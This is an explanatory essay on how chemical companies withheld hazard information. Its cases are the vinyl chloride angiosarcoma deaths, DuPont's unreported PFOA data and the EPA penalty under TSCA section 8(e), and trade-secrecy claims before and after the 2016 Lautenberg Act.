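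The agreement covered Maltoni's animal experiments but not deaths among workers. John Creech, a doctor who worked for Goodrich in Louisville, Kentucky, had identified the bone disease among its workers in 1964. He now found that four men from the plant's polymerisation section had died of liver angiosarcoma, one in 1968, one in 1971 and two in 1973. At the national rate, a plant with several hundred workers should have had fewer than one case in 10,000 years.

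On 22 January 1974 Goodrich told NIOSH about three of the deaths, and issued a press release the next day. It could do both without revealing anything about the Italian experiments. Soffritti and colleagues believe that Maltoni's results influenced the decision, because his animals had developed the same rare cancer. If so, the secret research helped Goodrich see what the deaths meant. Two years later Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which created a duty to report substantial risks.

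NIOSH sent investigators to Louisville within days. On 15 February Maltoni described his experiments at a public hearing of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets the legal limits on workplace exposure. Creech eventually traced seven cases at the plant, all among reactor cleaners. By 1983 a registry kept by ICI listed 103 cases among vinyl chloride workers worldwide. These cancers can take many years to develop, so disclosure in November 1972 would probably not have saved the men who died in 1973. But it might have spared other workers fourteen months of heavy exposure.

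### The dispute over Markowitz and Rosner

The public knows about the secrecy agreement largely because of a lawsuit. Billy Baggett Jr., a lawyer in Lake Charles, Louisiana, represented the widow of a chemical worker who had died of angiosarcoma. He obtained enough company papers and MCA records through discovery to fill a house. Markowitz and Rosner examined these documents in the 1990s. They acknowledge that plaintiffs' lawyers have employed them as expert witnesses.

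In 2004 Markowitz was due to testify in Mississippi for a former chemical worker with liver cancer. *The Chemical Industry Attack on 2 Historians* (Wiener, 2005) reports that lawyers for the companies, including Dow, Monsanto and Goodrich, subpoenaed five of the scholars who had reviewed the book for its publisher. One of them, David Kotelchuck, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that it was "perfectly reasonable" for the companies to question people who knew about the evidence. He intended to tell the lawyers that the book was scientifically sound.

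The companies also hired Philip Scranton, a business historian at Rutgers University, who wrote a 41-page critique. According to Markowitz and Rosner's *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians*, published by History News Network, he accused them of inaccuracy, misrepresentation, oversimplification, advocacy, poor documentation and breaking their profession's ethical code. He objected that they had suggested some of their reviewers and had known who the reviewers were. Wiener replies that university presses often ask authors for suggestions, and that this book had eight outside reviewers instead of the usual two or three. The vice president for research of the American Historical Association found no breach of its standards.

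Scranton also questioned whether the historians could write of "industry" when describing the memos and meetings of the MCA's members. Graham makes a similar point more persuasively. She values the histories in the book but rejects its picture of industry as a "deceitful monolith". Only two companies answered the MCA's March 1973 letter, and they disagreed with each other, which supports her view.

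The MCA is now called the American Chemistry Council. In 2002 its vice-president, Terry Yosie, said that events of 40 years earlier did not reflect the present industry. *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research* (Price 2005), written on the council's behalf, criticized a related article by Sass and colleagues and argued that recent studies found only weak links between vinyl chloride and cancers outside the liver. Even if that is right, it gives no other explanation for the liver cancers.

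The documents show that companies knew about tumours at half the legal limit, agreed in writing to keep them secret, and recognised that silence towards the government might look criminal. They do not show that anyone at the November 1972 meeting expected workers to die, and Best's notes weaken the claim that the industry concealed the 250 ppm result in July 1973. In *The Trials and Tribulations of Two Historians*, Rosner and Markowitz (2009) accept that records can show who was at a meeting without showing what they were thinking. In a lawsuit over lead paint, a lawyer asked Rosner whether a trade association official had sincerely believed his own reassurances. Rosner said he didn't know, though he thought it very odd that the man could have suspected nothing.

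### The new exposure limit

OSHA issued an emergency limit of 50 ppm on 5 April 1974. The next month Maltoni reported that rats exposed to 50 ppm had developed cancer too. OSHA then proposed to eliminate all detectable exposure. *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High* (Rolman, 1974) reports that Joseph Fath, a vice president of the manufacturer Tenneco, called this "unrealistic and impossible" at a June hearing. He predicted that reaching even five times the proposed level would take two to three years and at least $10 million. Industry estimates of the total cost ran as high as $90 billion, with 2 million jobs lost.

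In October OSHA settled on a limit of 1 ppm averaged over the working day, with a ceiling of 5 ppm. The plastics industry appealed and lost in January 1975. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice who heard the case, said that despite years of warnings "nothing was done". Compliance actually cost $278 million, according to an analysis in 2000. The legal limit was still 500 ppm when Goodrich reported the deaths, and it fell to 1 ppm on 1 April 1975, less than fifteen months later.

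## DuPont, 3M and the duty to report substantial risk

Since 1 January 1977, section 8(e) of TSCA has required companies to report substantial risks to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress was responding to a concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose the dangers of their chemicals. The EPA Alumni Association's history *Toxic Substances* gives vinyl chloride as an example. EPA has received more than 20,000 reports under section 8(e). But it learned only in 2001, from a lawyer who was suing DuPont, that the company had known for twenty years that PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon, passed from pregnant workers to their babies.

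### What section 8(e) requires

The duty covers anyone who manufactures, processes or distributes a chemical in commerce, so a university scientist who discovers the same danger does not have to report it. Under EPA's (2003) guidance, a company has obtained information as soon as any officer or employee who can appreciate its significance has it. Directors therefore cannot defend a failure to report by saying that the company's toxicologist did not tell them. According to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, the staff who manage a company's reporting are personally liable under civil and criminal law. If the company has no reporting procedure, every officer and employee is responsible.

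The U.S. Code requires a company to report information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. EPA defines a substantial risk as one of considerable concern because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The evidence need not be complete or definitive, and for the gravest effects, such as cancer and birth defects, EPA gives little weight to how many people are exposed. A company may therefore have to report a single sound study in rats before anyone knows whether the chemical harms people.

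The statute requires the company to report "immediately", which EPA interprets as within 30 calendar days. A company may stay silent only if it has actual knowledge that EPA has already been adequately informed. DuPont took a looser view and considered itself exempt as long as some information about the substance was public, according to *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026), a law review article based on thousands of the company's internal documents.

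The company is the first to judge whether a risk is substantial, and EPA acknowledges that its guidance on the question is not binding. Shapira and Zingales think this makes it easy for companies to avoid reporting, because a manager can admit to having evidence of some risk but deny having evidence of a substantial one.

The penalty for failing to report a substantial risk grows with each day of delay, with no limit on the number of days. The maximum was $25,000 a day until January 1997 and $27,500 for some years after that. But EPA's penalty policy reserves the full daily amount for cases in which the failure to report directly disrupted the agency's work on a serious risk. In other cases the company pays the maximum for the first day and a thirtieth of it for each later day.

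### The amnesty of 1991

By 1991 EPA wanted to collect the studies that companies should already have sent. Some companies said they were discouraged from auditing their old studies because any overdue report they found could bring a high penalty. EPA (1991) responded with a one-time Compliance Audit Program. A company that registered would search its own files, hand over what it found, and pay a fixed sum for each late study, up to an overall limit. Several companies paid $1 million, then the most EPA had collected under section 8(e).

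Companies submitted about 11,000 reports. According to Shapira and Zingales, that was four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined, and perhaps around half of all the reports EPA has ever received. They infer that companies had been under-reporting on a huge scale. They are probably right, but the number may exaggerate the problem. Once a company had reached the limit on its payments, it could add doubtful studies at no extra cost, so some of the 11,000 may not have been reportable.

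The programme worked less well for pollution. In June 1991 EPA suspended its guidance on when a company must report that a chemical has spread through air, water or soil, but insisted that the duty to report continued. It did not replace the guidance until June 2003. In a 1996 agreement, it promised companies in the programme that it would not seek penalties over contamination data from before the new guidance. DuPont, which had registered in July 1991, later relied on this promise in its defence.

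### What DuPont learned about PFOA

PFOA, or perfluorooctanoic acid, is a synthetic compound that DuPont's staff often called C8. It stabilises the reaction that produces Teflon. From 1951 DuPont bought it from 3M and used it at the Washington Works, a plant on the Ohio River in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA through its chimneys, its outflow pipes and the landfills it used.

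By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 the company's doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and a year later its laboratory reported that the chemical damaged rats' eyes and killed dogs. By then DuPont also knew that PFOA does not break down in the environment and accumulates in the body. EPA later estimated its half-life in human blood at about 4.4 years.

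In March 1981, 3M warned DuPont about a study in which the fetuses of rats exposed to PFOA had developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont's scientists reviewed the study and judged it valid. The company then monitored seven pregnant workers and found PFOA in umbilical cord blood. Two of the seven babies had eye and nostril defects.

Two of the seven births involved defects, a rate of 29%, and DuPont's own guidelines had treated 20% as alarming. With only seven births, chance could have produced the result. But section 8(e) covers information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk, even if it falls short of proof, and the defects resembled those in the rats. DuPont moved women out of the PFOA unit until it could establish a safe level of exposure, but did not tell the government or the plant's neighbours what it had found.

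In 1984 DuPont sent employees to quietly collect tap water from their homes and other places near the plant, and the samples contained PFOA. That May the heads of DuPont's business units met at headquarters with scientific and legal staff to choose between ending the use of PFOA, cutting emissions, and continuing as before. The medical and legal departments favoured ending its use. The executives worried about losing a very profitable business, so they continued using it and spent nothing on cutting emissions. DuPont then more than doubled production.

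A memo of the meeting recorded a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". Shapira and Zingales point out that the memo omitted key details about the chemical. They accept that the documents don't show senior managers consciously deciding to harm anyone. They take much of this history from a memoir by Robert Bilott, the lawyer who sued the company, but the University of Chicago's Stigler Center has put several documents online, including the memo and the pregnancy test results.

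DuPont kept testing the community's drinking water for PFOA, and in June 1991 it set a provisional limit of 1 part per billion (ppb). According to EPA's later complaint, the company reviewed its water data that same month to decide whether to report them, found one sample at 3.9 ppb, and concluded that it did not need to report. It registered for the amnesty nine days after it began that review.

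### Bilott's documents and the settlement

In the late 1990s the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, hired Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies. He searched tens of thousands of internal documents and found a passing reference to PFOA. 3M's announcement that it would stop making the chemical helped him work out what it was. The announcement came after a 3M employee took concerns to the regulator.

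On 6 March 2001 Bilott sent EPA copies of documents on the pregnant workers and the tap water. In a 2005 memo explaining its settlement with DuPont, EPA wrote that it had previously seen PFOA pass from mother to fetus only in laboratory animals. EPA filed a complaint against DuPont in July 2004 and a second that December, after Bilott had sent it blood tests from twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 ppb, compared with about 5 ppb in the general population. DuPont then delivered 41 boxes of papers, in which EPA found three more unreported studies.

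| What DuPont had not reported | When DuPont had it | When EPA got it | Penalty EPA calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA passing from pregnant workers to their babies | June 1981 | March 2001 | Up to $183.8 million |
| PFOA in tap water above DuPont's own guideline | By 1991 | March 2001 | $1.0 million |
| The 1981 human data, when EPA asked for toxicity information under a waste permit | 1981; EPA asked in May 1997 | March 2001 | $312,300 |
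| Blood tests of twelve neighbours | By August 2004 | September 2004 | $42,250 |
| Blood tests of ten other neighbours | 2004 | December 2004 | Not itemised |
| Three inhalation studies in rats of related chemicals | July and August 1997 | December 2004 | About $4.5 million |

The waste permit count fell under a different law, and the other seven counts, including one for each rat study, fell under section 8(e). DuPont claimed the identities of the three chemicals in the rat studies as confidential business information, so the public could learn that the company had withheld the results but not which chemicals had been tested.

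In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a civil penalty of $10.25 million and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) described the penalty as the largest civil administrative penalty in the agency's history. It was more than ten times any earlier penalty under section 8(e), but less than 6% of the maximum penalty for the 1981 data alone.

In its memo, EPA explained why it accepted so much less. The maximum assumed 7,204 days of silence at the full daily rate. If a judge decided that the silence had not directly disrupted EPA's work, the figure would fall to $6.1 million. DuPont was ready to argue that it had not, because the company had already submitted similar data from animals and the human data merely confirmed them. DuPont could also invoke a five-year limit on civil penalties, which might reduce the maximum to $16.6 million or bar the claim entirely. If it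 had won the lower daily rate and limited the penalty to five years, it would have owed only about $550,000.

The tap water count was even weaker because of an amnesty EPA had promised in 1996, which DuPont argued covered its water data. The judge refused to dismiss the count but wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the agreement. EPA feared that it would recover nothing.

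DuPont was to spend most of the project money, $5 million, on independent laboratory tests of whether nine of its commercial products broke down into PFOA. The tests proved harder than expected. According to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*, the remaining $1.5 million went to research equipment for two universities in 2013, eight years after the settlement.

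Meanwhile, the level of PFOA considered safe in drinking water had changed several times. A team set up under a West Virginia state order chose a threshold of 150 ppb, 150 times DuPont's earlier guideline of 1 ppb. EPA adopted the team's figure in 2002 when it ordered DuPont to supply clean water to affected households. The head of the team and DuPont's leading PFOA toxicologist had both destroyed their notes, but files recovered from the team leader's computer in a court-ordered search showed that she had originally favoured 1 ppb. EPA lowered the threshold to 0.5 ppb in 2006, 0.4 ppb in 2009 and 0.07 ppb in 2017, less than a two-thousandth of the state team's figure.

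### The C8 Science Panel

Bilott also brought a class action for about 70,000 people whose drinking water contained PFOA. In a 2004 settlement, DuPont agreed to help an independent science panel examine whether the chemical had made people ill. Lawyers in such cases usually divide the money among their clients and themselves, but Bilott's team used a $70 million award to offer $400 to each resident who gave a blood sample and answered questions about their health. About 65,000 residents took part.

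This solved two problems that normally defeat research on industrial chemicals. Outsiders rarely know who was exposed, as with the vinyl chloride workers, but here a blood test could measure exposure. Detecting a rare disease also requires many participants. Shapira and Zingales, using calculations from the medical monitoring programme that followed, estimate that each year of high exposure caused about one additional case of testicular cancer among the 70,000 residents, an increase too small for any local doctor to have noticed.

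In 2012 the panel linked PFOA to six conditions: high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, testicular cancer, kidney cancer and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It did not list birth defects, which had alarmed DuPont in 1981. That omission doesn't excuse the company's silence, because the duty to report depends on what the evidence reasonably supports when a company obtains it.

About 3,500 residents with the listed diseases had claims against DuPont. Juries awarded damages of $1.6 million to $12.5 million in the first few trials, and in February 2017 the company settled all the claims for $670.7 million. The panel's findings gave the residents the evidence they needed to win, and so cost DuPont far more than the EPA penalty did.

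### Whether silence paid

Shapira and Zingales ask whether DuPont's decision in 1984 was profitable for its shareholders. They use a standard model from the economics of crime, in which a company that cares only about money continues to pollute when

B > π × (L + R)

B is what the company gains by polluting, π is the probability that somebody catches it, L is the legal cost if that happens, and R is the cost to its reputation.

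The memo of the 1984 meeting gives the figures for B. An incinerator to destroy the PFOA would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. In 1984 money that comes to about $19 million, which DuPont saved by doing nothing. (Giving up PFOA altogether would have put profits worth about $1.1 billion at risk, but DuPont didn't have to do that to protect its neighbours.)

L is the total DuPont eventually paid, over $1.1 billion. DuPont paid most of it decades later, and a dollar due in 33 years is worth much less than a dollar today, because a company can invest the money in the meantime. Shapira and Zingales discount the payments at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term US government debt in 1984. At that rate, the $670.7 million settlement of 2017 was worth about $31 million in 1984, and all the legal payments together were worth about $100 million.

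If R is zero, the incinerator pays for itself only when π × $100 million exceeds $19 million, which means the chance of getting caught must be above 19%. Below that, a manager who foresaw all the lawsuits and damages would still have saved money by polluting. If the payments had come ten years sooner, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the threshold would have dropped to 7.4%.

The incinerator was clearly worth its cost to society. Shapira and Zingales estimated the harm to health at $369 million in 1984 dollars, almost twenty times the cost of the incinerator, and they counted only the six diseases among the 70,000 residents.

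Section 8(e) added very little to the cost of staying silent. The 2005 penalty and projects came to $16.5 million, or about $2.3 million in 1984 at the same discount rate. Sending EPA the pregnancy data would have cost almost nothing, but it might have led the agency to demand an incinerator or restrict the chemical. So even a manager certain that EPA would find out could have preferred the penalty to the likely consequences of reporting.

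Shapira and Zingales argue that the chance of getting caught was below 19%, because DuPont's defeat required four unlikely events. A lawyer who knew the industry from the inside took the farmers' case. DuPont's staff wrote candid emails before they understood that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill, and Bilott's team spent its award on research. If four independent events each had a 50% chance of happening, all four would happen only 6.25% of the time.

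This is the weakest part of the argument. Almost any outcome looks improbable if one lists every step that led to it, and the truth could have come out in other ways. 3M's announcement, for example, might have led another lawyer or a government laboratory to test the water. Some of the four events also had more effect on how much DuPont paid than on whether it was caught. The article's evidence that managers expected a large bill is a phrase from internal documents, "number one legal issue", which it dates to the 1980s in one place and to the early 1990s in another. The calculation shows that pollution could have been profitable, but not that anyone at the 1984 meeting made this calculation.

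Setting R, the reputational cost, to zero is easier to defend when R applies to the people who made the decision. DuPont had 29 directors in 1984. By 2003, when the press began to cover PFOA seriously, 19 of them had died or retired, and Shapira and Zingales found no coverage linking the other 10 to the chemical.

### The incentive not to look

EPA tells companies that section 8(e) does not require them to search for information, which leaves the gap Wagner saw in disclosure rules. The agency adds that negligence or intentional avoidance is no excuse, and that a company is responsible for what a prudent person in its position would know. A manager therefore can't avoid the duty by refusing to open a laboratory report. The standard is much harder to apply to an experiment that nobody has run, since even a prudent person cannot know the result.

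Other parts of TSCA did little to fill the gap. The law exempted chemicals already on the market in 1976, including PFOA, from the review it required for new ones. EPA needed evidence of risk before it could order a company to test these existing chemicals. *Chemical Regulation*, a 2005 report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that the law left EPA to do most of the slow, expensive work of obtaining data on them. Companies had to notify EPA before they made a new chemical, but did not have to test it first. EPA's *1989 TSCA Industry Seminar Questions and Answers* noted that very few of these notices contained any data on health or environmental effects.

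DuPont's managers seem to have seen an advantage in not knowing more about the risks of PFOA. In 1991 company scientists asked for money to study its effects further, but executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued". An in-house lawyer held workshops on what staff should not write about the chemical, and in 1994 the recipients of an internal memo on its effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding. None of the eight counts in EPA's case concerned the study that DuPont declined to fund.

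But DuPont had tested its neighbours' tap water and its workers' blood while section 8(e) was in force. Managers need some of this information to protect their staff and estimate their liability, so a duty to report does not end all research. DuPont's refusal also shows fear of lawsuits more clearly than fear of EPA, whose penalties were small in comparison.

The amnesty is better evidence that penalties affect what companies look for. Companies had told EPA that the threat of fines stopped them from auditing their old files. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but they submitted thousands of studies when EPA limited the fines. Those studies already existed, however, so the amnesty cannot show how many experiments companies never commissioned.

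After the case against DuPont began, EPA received significantly more substantial-risk reports and other useful information from industry, an increase it attributed to the case. At least one company may not have changed its behavior. EWG (2021), a letter to EPA from the advocacy group Environmental Working Group, alleges that managers at the chemical maker Solvay received the results of a rat study on a PFOA-like compound in June 2005. The study had found no dose that was harmless to male rats. Solvay sent EPA a summary in February 2011, more than five years after DuPont's record penalty.

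## Trade secrecy claims under US chemical law and the 2016 reform

DuPont claimed the chemical names in its overdue rat studies as confidential business information (CBI), the legal term for information a company gives a regulator but wants kept from the public as a trade secret. Workers who handled one of the chemicals every day could not have known that the results concerned them.

DuPont was following common practice. The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) describes how companies routinely removed chemical names from their substantial-risk reports. A reader could learn that a substance had caused tumours in rats but, without its name, could not find out whether it was in the local river.

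### Claims that EPA rarely checked

Section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) governs secrecy. Congress wanted the public to see health and safety studies, but the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs a Coordinated Plan to Oversee Its Toxic Substances Control Act* (2010) notes that companies could still request protection for confidential business information in them. Claims took little effort to make, usually needed no justification at the time, and had no expiry date. EPA then kept the information confidential unless the company gave up the claim, another law or a court required its release, or the agency's lawyers ruled against the company.

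In 2005 GAO reported that companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95% of the notices they filed before making a new chemical. The official who handled challenges said EPA disputed about 14 claims a year. The agency was receiving roughly 1,500 new-chemical notices a year, so it disputed about one claim for every hundred notices with a confidentiality claim.

Companies withdrew nearly all the secrecy claims that EPA challenged. The agency had picked claims it already suspected, mostly about health and safety studies of chemicals in current use, so the withdrawals don't show that most claims were baseless. But companies that gave up their claims as soon as EPA questioned them probably had little need for secrecy.

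*Decades of Out of Control CBI* (2025), a document submitted to the Vermont legislature, states that 15% to 18% of substantial-risk reports contained confidential business information (CBI) claims in 1983–85 and that the share rose after that.

In 1994, GAO reported that EPA considered many trade secrecy claims unnecessary but lacked the resources to challenge them. In 2013, GAO wrote that nobody knew how many of the claims were warranted, because EPA still did not routinely challenge them.

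State officials generally could not see the confidential material either. Illinois regulators got access to some of it for a study, with the companies' cooperation, and found highly toxic substances that belonged in the state's emergency plans. They also found that some companies had sent information to EPA but had apparently failed to send it to the state as the law required.

EPA drew up a plan in the 1990s to discourage unwarranted claims. The plan would have required senior managers to certify that a claim met the legal requirements, and companies to reassert their claims after some years. EPA did not carry out most of it. By 2005 industry representatives were telling GAO that they did not object in principle to reasserting claims if at least five years or so had passed.

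### The argument over chemical names

In 2010 EPA announced that it would treat a chemical's name as part of any health and safety study of it. Under the policy, which EWG quotes, a company could keep the name secret only if it disclosed how the company made the chemical or the proportions of a mixture. Some names do disclose this kind of information. For example, complex substances are often named "reaction products of A with B", which reveals the ingredients to competitors.

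The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, welcomed the policy and EPA's decision to review old claims as well as new ones (EDF, 2010). It asked why Congress would have given the public a right to data from health studies and then let companies hide which chemical the data described.

Industry lawyers answered in the Chemical Regulation Reporter that TSCA as a whole reflects a consistent concern for keeping chemical identities secret, and that Congress meant EPA to protect these identities even in health studies while giving the public what it needs to evaluate the results. Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law organisation, responded to a similar paper from the American Chemistry Council by arguing that the statute does not allow such balancing. Section 14 protected trade secrets in general but removed that protection from data in health and safety studies, unless the data revealed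 a process or the make-up of a mixture.

Earthjustice had the better argument on the wording of the law, but the industry's commercial worry is real. A systematic chemical name describes a molecule's structure, so a rival can learn from it what to make without paying for the years of research that found it. *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information* notes that businesses in the United States and abroad often use freedom-of-information requests to ask EPA for what their competitors have submitted.

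The studies also have commercial value. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019) argue that the studies are expensive to produce and that access to them should reflect the owner's intellectual property. If EPA publishes a full report, a competitor may be able to use it instead of paying for its own study.

Disclosing a chemical's name harms a company less if rivals can already buy the product and identify the compound in a laboratory. Secrecy then mainly keeps the name from people without laboratories, such as the factory's neighbours. The industry's case for secrecy is much stronger for a new compound that is not yet on sale or is hard to analyse.

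One compromise is a structurally descriptive generic name. A company that sells 1-bromo-2-methylbutane, a branched chain of five carbon atoms with a bromine atom at one end, could publicly call it a "bromoalkane". A toxicologist would know that it contains bromine and could compare it with similar compounds, while a competitor would still have to work out the chain's length and shape. The name "halogenated hydrocarbon" would protect the company better but give the toxicologist much less information.

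A generic name serves both interests fairly well when the reader wants to know what kind of hazard to expect. It is less useful to a town that wants to test its drinking water, because a laboratory generally needs to know which compound to measure.

### Section 14 after the Lautenberg Act

Congress rewrote section 14 in June 2016 as part of the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) describes the act as the first major overhaul of TSCA and notes that both parties supported it.

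Under the current U.S. Code, the general ban on disclosing trade secrets does not cover health and safety studies of a chemical that is on the market or for which the law requires testing or advance notice. EPA also cannot use the trade secret exemption to refuse a freedom-of-information request for such a study. But the act does not authorise EPA to release information, including formulas and molecular structures, that discloses a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. A company can therefore still try to keep a chemical's name out of a released study by arguing that the name reveals the manufacturing process.

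A company must claim confidentiality when it submits the information. It must state that it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that others could not readily discover the information through reverse engineering. It must also justify the claim in writing, and an authorised official must certify that the statements are true.

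Companies do not have to justify secrecy claims for details of manufacturing processes, the names of customers and suppliers, specific production volumes, the exact composition of mixtures, or the name of a new chemical before anyone offers it for sale. Once the chemical is offered for sale, a company that wants to keep its name secret has to justify the claim and supply a generic name that is as specific as practicable.

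EPA must review every claim to keep a chemical's name secret once the chemical is on the market, and at least 25% of all other claims that need justification. It has 90 days to decide. Protection lasts ten years, and a company can ask for repeated ten-year extensions if it shows each time that it still needs the secrecy.

The act also lets some people see CBI while it remains secret from everyone else.

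| Who may see it | Conditions |
|---|---|
| State, local and tribal governments | A written request, a legal purpose, and an agreement with EPA to keep the information confidential |
| Doctors and nurses treating a patient, and government health or environmental staff | A written statement of need and a signed confidentiality agreement |
| Doctors, nurses, poison control centres and first responders in an emergency | A request based on a reasonable suspicion; paperwork only if the company asks for it, and it can come afterwards |
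| Authorised committees of Congress | A written request |

Anyone who obtains protected information in this way and deliberately passes it on can go to prison for up to a year. The act exempts medical staff who tell a patient what the patient needs to know for diagnosis or treatment.

### One report under the old rules and the new

Suppose the imaginary solvent plant sells 1-bromo-2-methylbutane, and a two-year study finds that it causes liver tumours in rats. In 1995 the plant sends EPA a substantial-risk report on time and marks the solvent's name as CBI. EPA's scientists can read the name, but the public version describes the doses and the tumours and leaves the name blank.

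A doctor in the next town is treating a man from the plant for liver damage. She might come across the public report, but she has no reason to connect it with him. Neither she nor the state health department can see the solvent's name. EPA disputes few secrecy claims, so it is unlikely to challenge this one, and the name could stay secret long after competitors have copied the solvent.

In 2026 the plant sends the same report. It now has to explain in writing why disclosure would hurt its business, and offer a generic name, "bromoalkane", for the public version. The solvent is on the market, so EPA must review the claim within 90 days. The plant's lawyers have to argue that the solvent's name reveals how the plant makes it. This is difficult because chemists can make a molecule this simple in several ways.

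If EPA rejects the claim, it tells the company why and generally waits 30 days before releasing the name. The company can sue in federal court during that time, and EPA cannot release the name until the court rules. If EPA approves the claim, it assigns the solvent a unique identifier and puts it on every public document about the solvent, so readers can collect all the studies of the same unnamed bromoalkane.

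The doctor can now get the solvent's specific name by signing a confidentiality agreement, but only if she has reason to suspect that her patient's exposure to it matters. The generic name may help her form that suspicion if the patient remembers that the drums at work mentioned bromine. If EPA later finds that the solvent presents an unreasonable risk, it must require the plant to justify its secrecy claim again. If EPA bans the solvent, the law presumes that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the plant's interest in secrecy.

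### How the reviews have gone

EPA did not announce its first decisions until three and a half years after the act took effect, according to Richard Denison, a scientist at EDF. In 2023 it issued a rule setting out the procedures for making, justifying and reviewing claims.

EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers June 2016 to 1 April 2025. Of the 10,693 cases with a final decision, EPA approved every claim in 6,483, rejected every claim in 3,042 and approved part of the request in 1,168. It rejected at least part of the company's request in 39% of these cases. Nearly all of these claims would have stood under the old system. The figure does not measure how often companies tried to hide a hazard, because a company can lose a claim by justifying it badly.

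EPA also listed 17,364 cases as still under review, more than it had decided in almost nine years. The backlog may be smaller, because the finished and pending cases add up to almost 35,000, while EPA gives the total as 25,027. The agency warns that it may need to correct its numbers.

EPA's separate review of names on the TSCA Inventory, its list of chemicals in US commerce, was also late. The agency extended the deadline from February 2024 to February 2026. In 2024 it sent out only 254 of 520 final decisions because of problems with its computer systems.

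The first ten-year claims began to expire on 22 June 2026. EPA (2026) published a list of them that April and promised to update it monthly. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*, a law firm's note to clients, says EPA expected claims in several thousand submissions to expire by the end of 2027. Companies worried about the paperwork and about notices going to staff who had left years before.

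EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026) explains that a confidentiality claim on a chemical's name lasts ten years from the first claim EPA approved for that name, and later submissions do not restart that period. A company must request an extension at least 30 days before the claim expires. If it doesn't, EPA can publish the information without further notice.

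Delay by EPA, by contrast, keeps information secret. In *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a webinar for companies, EPA said that it would release nothing until it had sent the required notice and finished any review. This is fair to a company with a genuine trade secret, which shouldn't lose it because an official is behind schedule. But a shortage of reviewers also keeps weak claims in force, much as it did before 2016. EPA must review every extension request, so it can't save time by reviewing only a sample.

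Companies can also go to court to prevent disclosure. In a case that EDF brought in 2020, a federal court ordered EPA to produce about 84 unredacted new-chemical notices by 23 March 2026, with limits on who could see them. Ten days before the deadline, the chemical maker Arkema sued to stop EPA from handing over its notices. Section 14 requires EPA to disclose protected information when a court orders it, but Arkema argued that this did not authorise such a broad disclosure. EPA missed the deadline and asked the court to suspend the order. According to Steptoe, both cases were still pending in spring 2026.

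### The reports EPA stopped posting

A report that contains no confidential business information (CBI) can still be hard to find. EPA used to post substantial-risk reports on ChemView, its public database, adding 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018. The Intercept reported that EPA received at least 1,240 more between January 2019 and November 2021 but posted only one. These reports described harms including cancer, brain damage and eye corrosion.

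EPA told The Intercept that it lacked the staff and money for a very manual process. In Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data* (2021), the agency said that the employee who updated the site had retired and that no law required it to keep the site current. Anyone who wanted immediate access to the new reports had to visit EPA's headquarters in Washington. This frustrated people including employees of businesses that used the reports to make their own safety decisions.

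Eve Gartner, a lawyer at Earthjustice, suspected that chemical companies had lobbied the first Trump administration to stop the postings. She offered no direct evidence, and the lapse continued for most of President Biden's first year. EPA's resources were limited, but in 2019 it moved some of the staff who entered the reports to work on an online tool, which employees called the "pizza tracker", that let companies follow their products through the approval process. EPA admitted giving the tool priority but denied shifting money to it specifically from the postings.

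Two EPA scientists told The Intercept that the agency's own risk assessors also had difficulty finding the reports, because they were in an internal database that was hard to search. One said the reports were "just going into a black hole". EPA disputed this and said its staff reviewed every report.

Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which represents government whistleblowers, sued for the missing reports in January 2022. EPA began posting them later that month, according to PEER's *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety Warnings* (2022). By November EPA had published more than 3,300 notices from the three years of the lapse (EPA 2022), far more than PEER or The Intercept had estimated. It said it would try to post new ones within a week of receiving them. The lawsuit probably hastened the change, since EPA had previously promised to post the reports only as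 resources allowed.

Posting a report doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Between 2006 and 2013 DuPont sent EPA 16 substantial-risk reports on GenX, its replacement for PFOA. The reports described cancer and reproductive problems in laboratory animals, and the studies were on ChemView. EPA made no announcement and took no action to protect the public. In October 2021 it issued its toxicity assessment, based largely on those reports. By then GenX had entered the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

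### Proposals to change the law in 2026

In early 2026, House and Senate committees released draft bills to amend TSCA. According to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, the House draft would revise many parts of the act, while the Senate draft focuses on how EPA reviews new chemicals. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would change the finding that EPA must make before ordering a company to test a chemical. It would also have EPA consider a foreseeable use of a chemical only if that use is more likely than not, so EPA could leave out a less likely use even if it would be dangerous.

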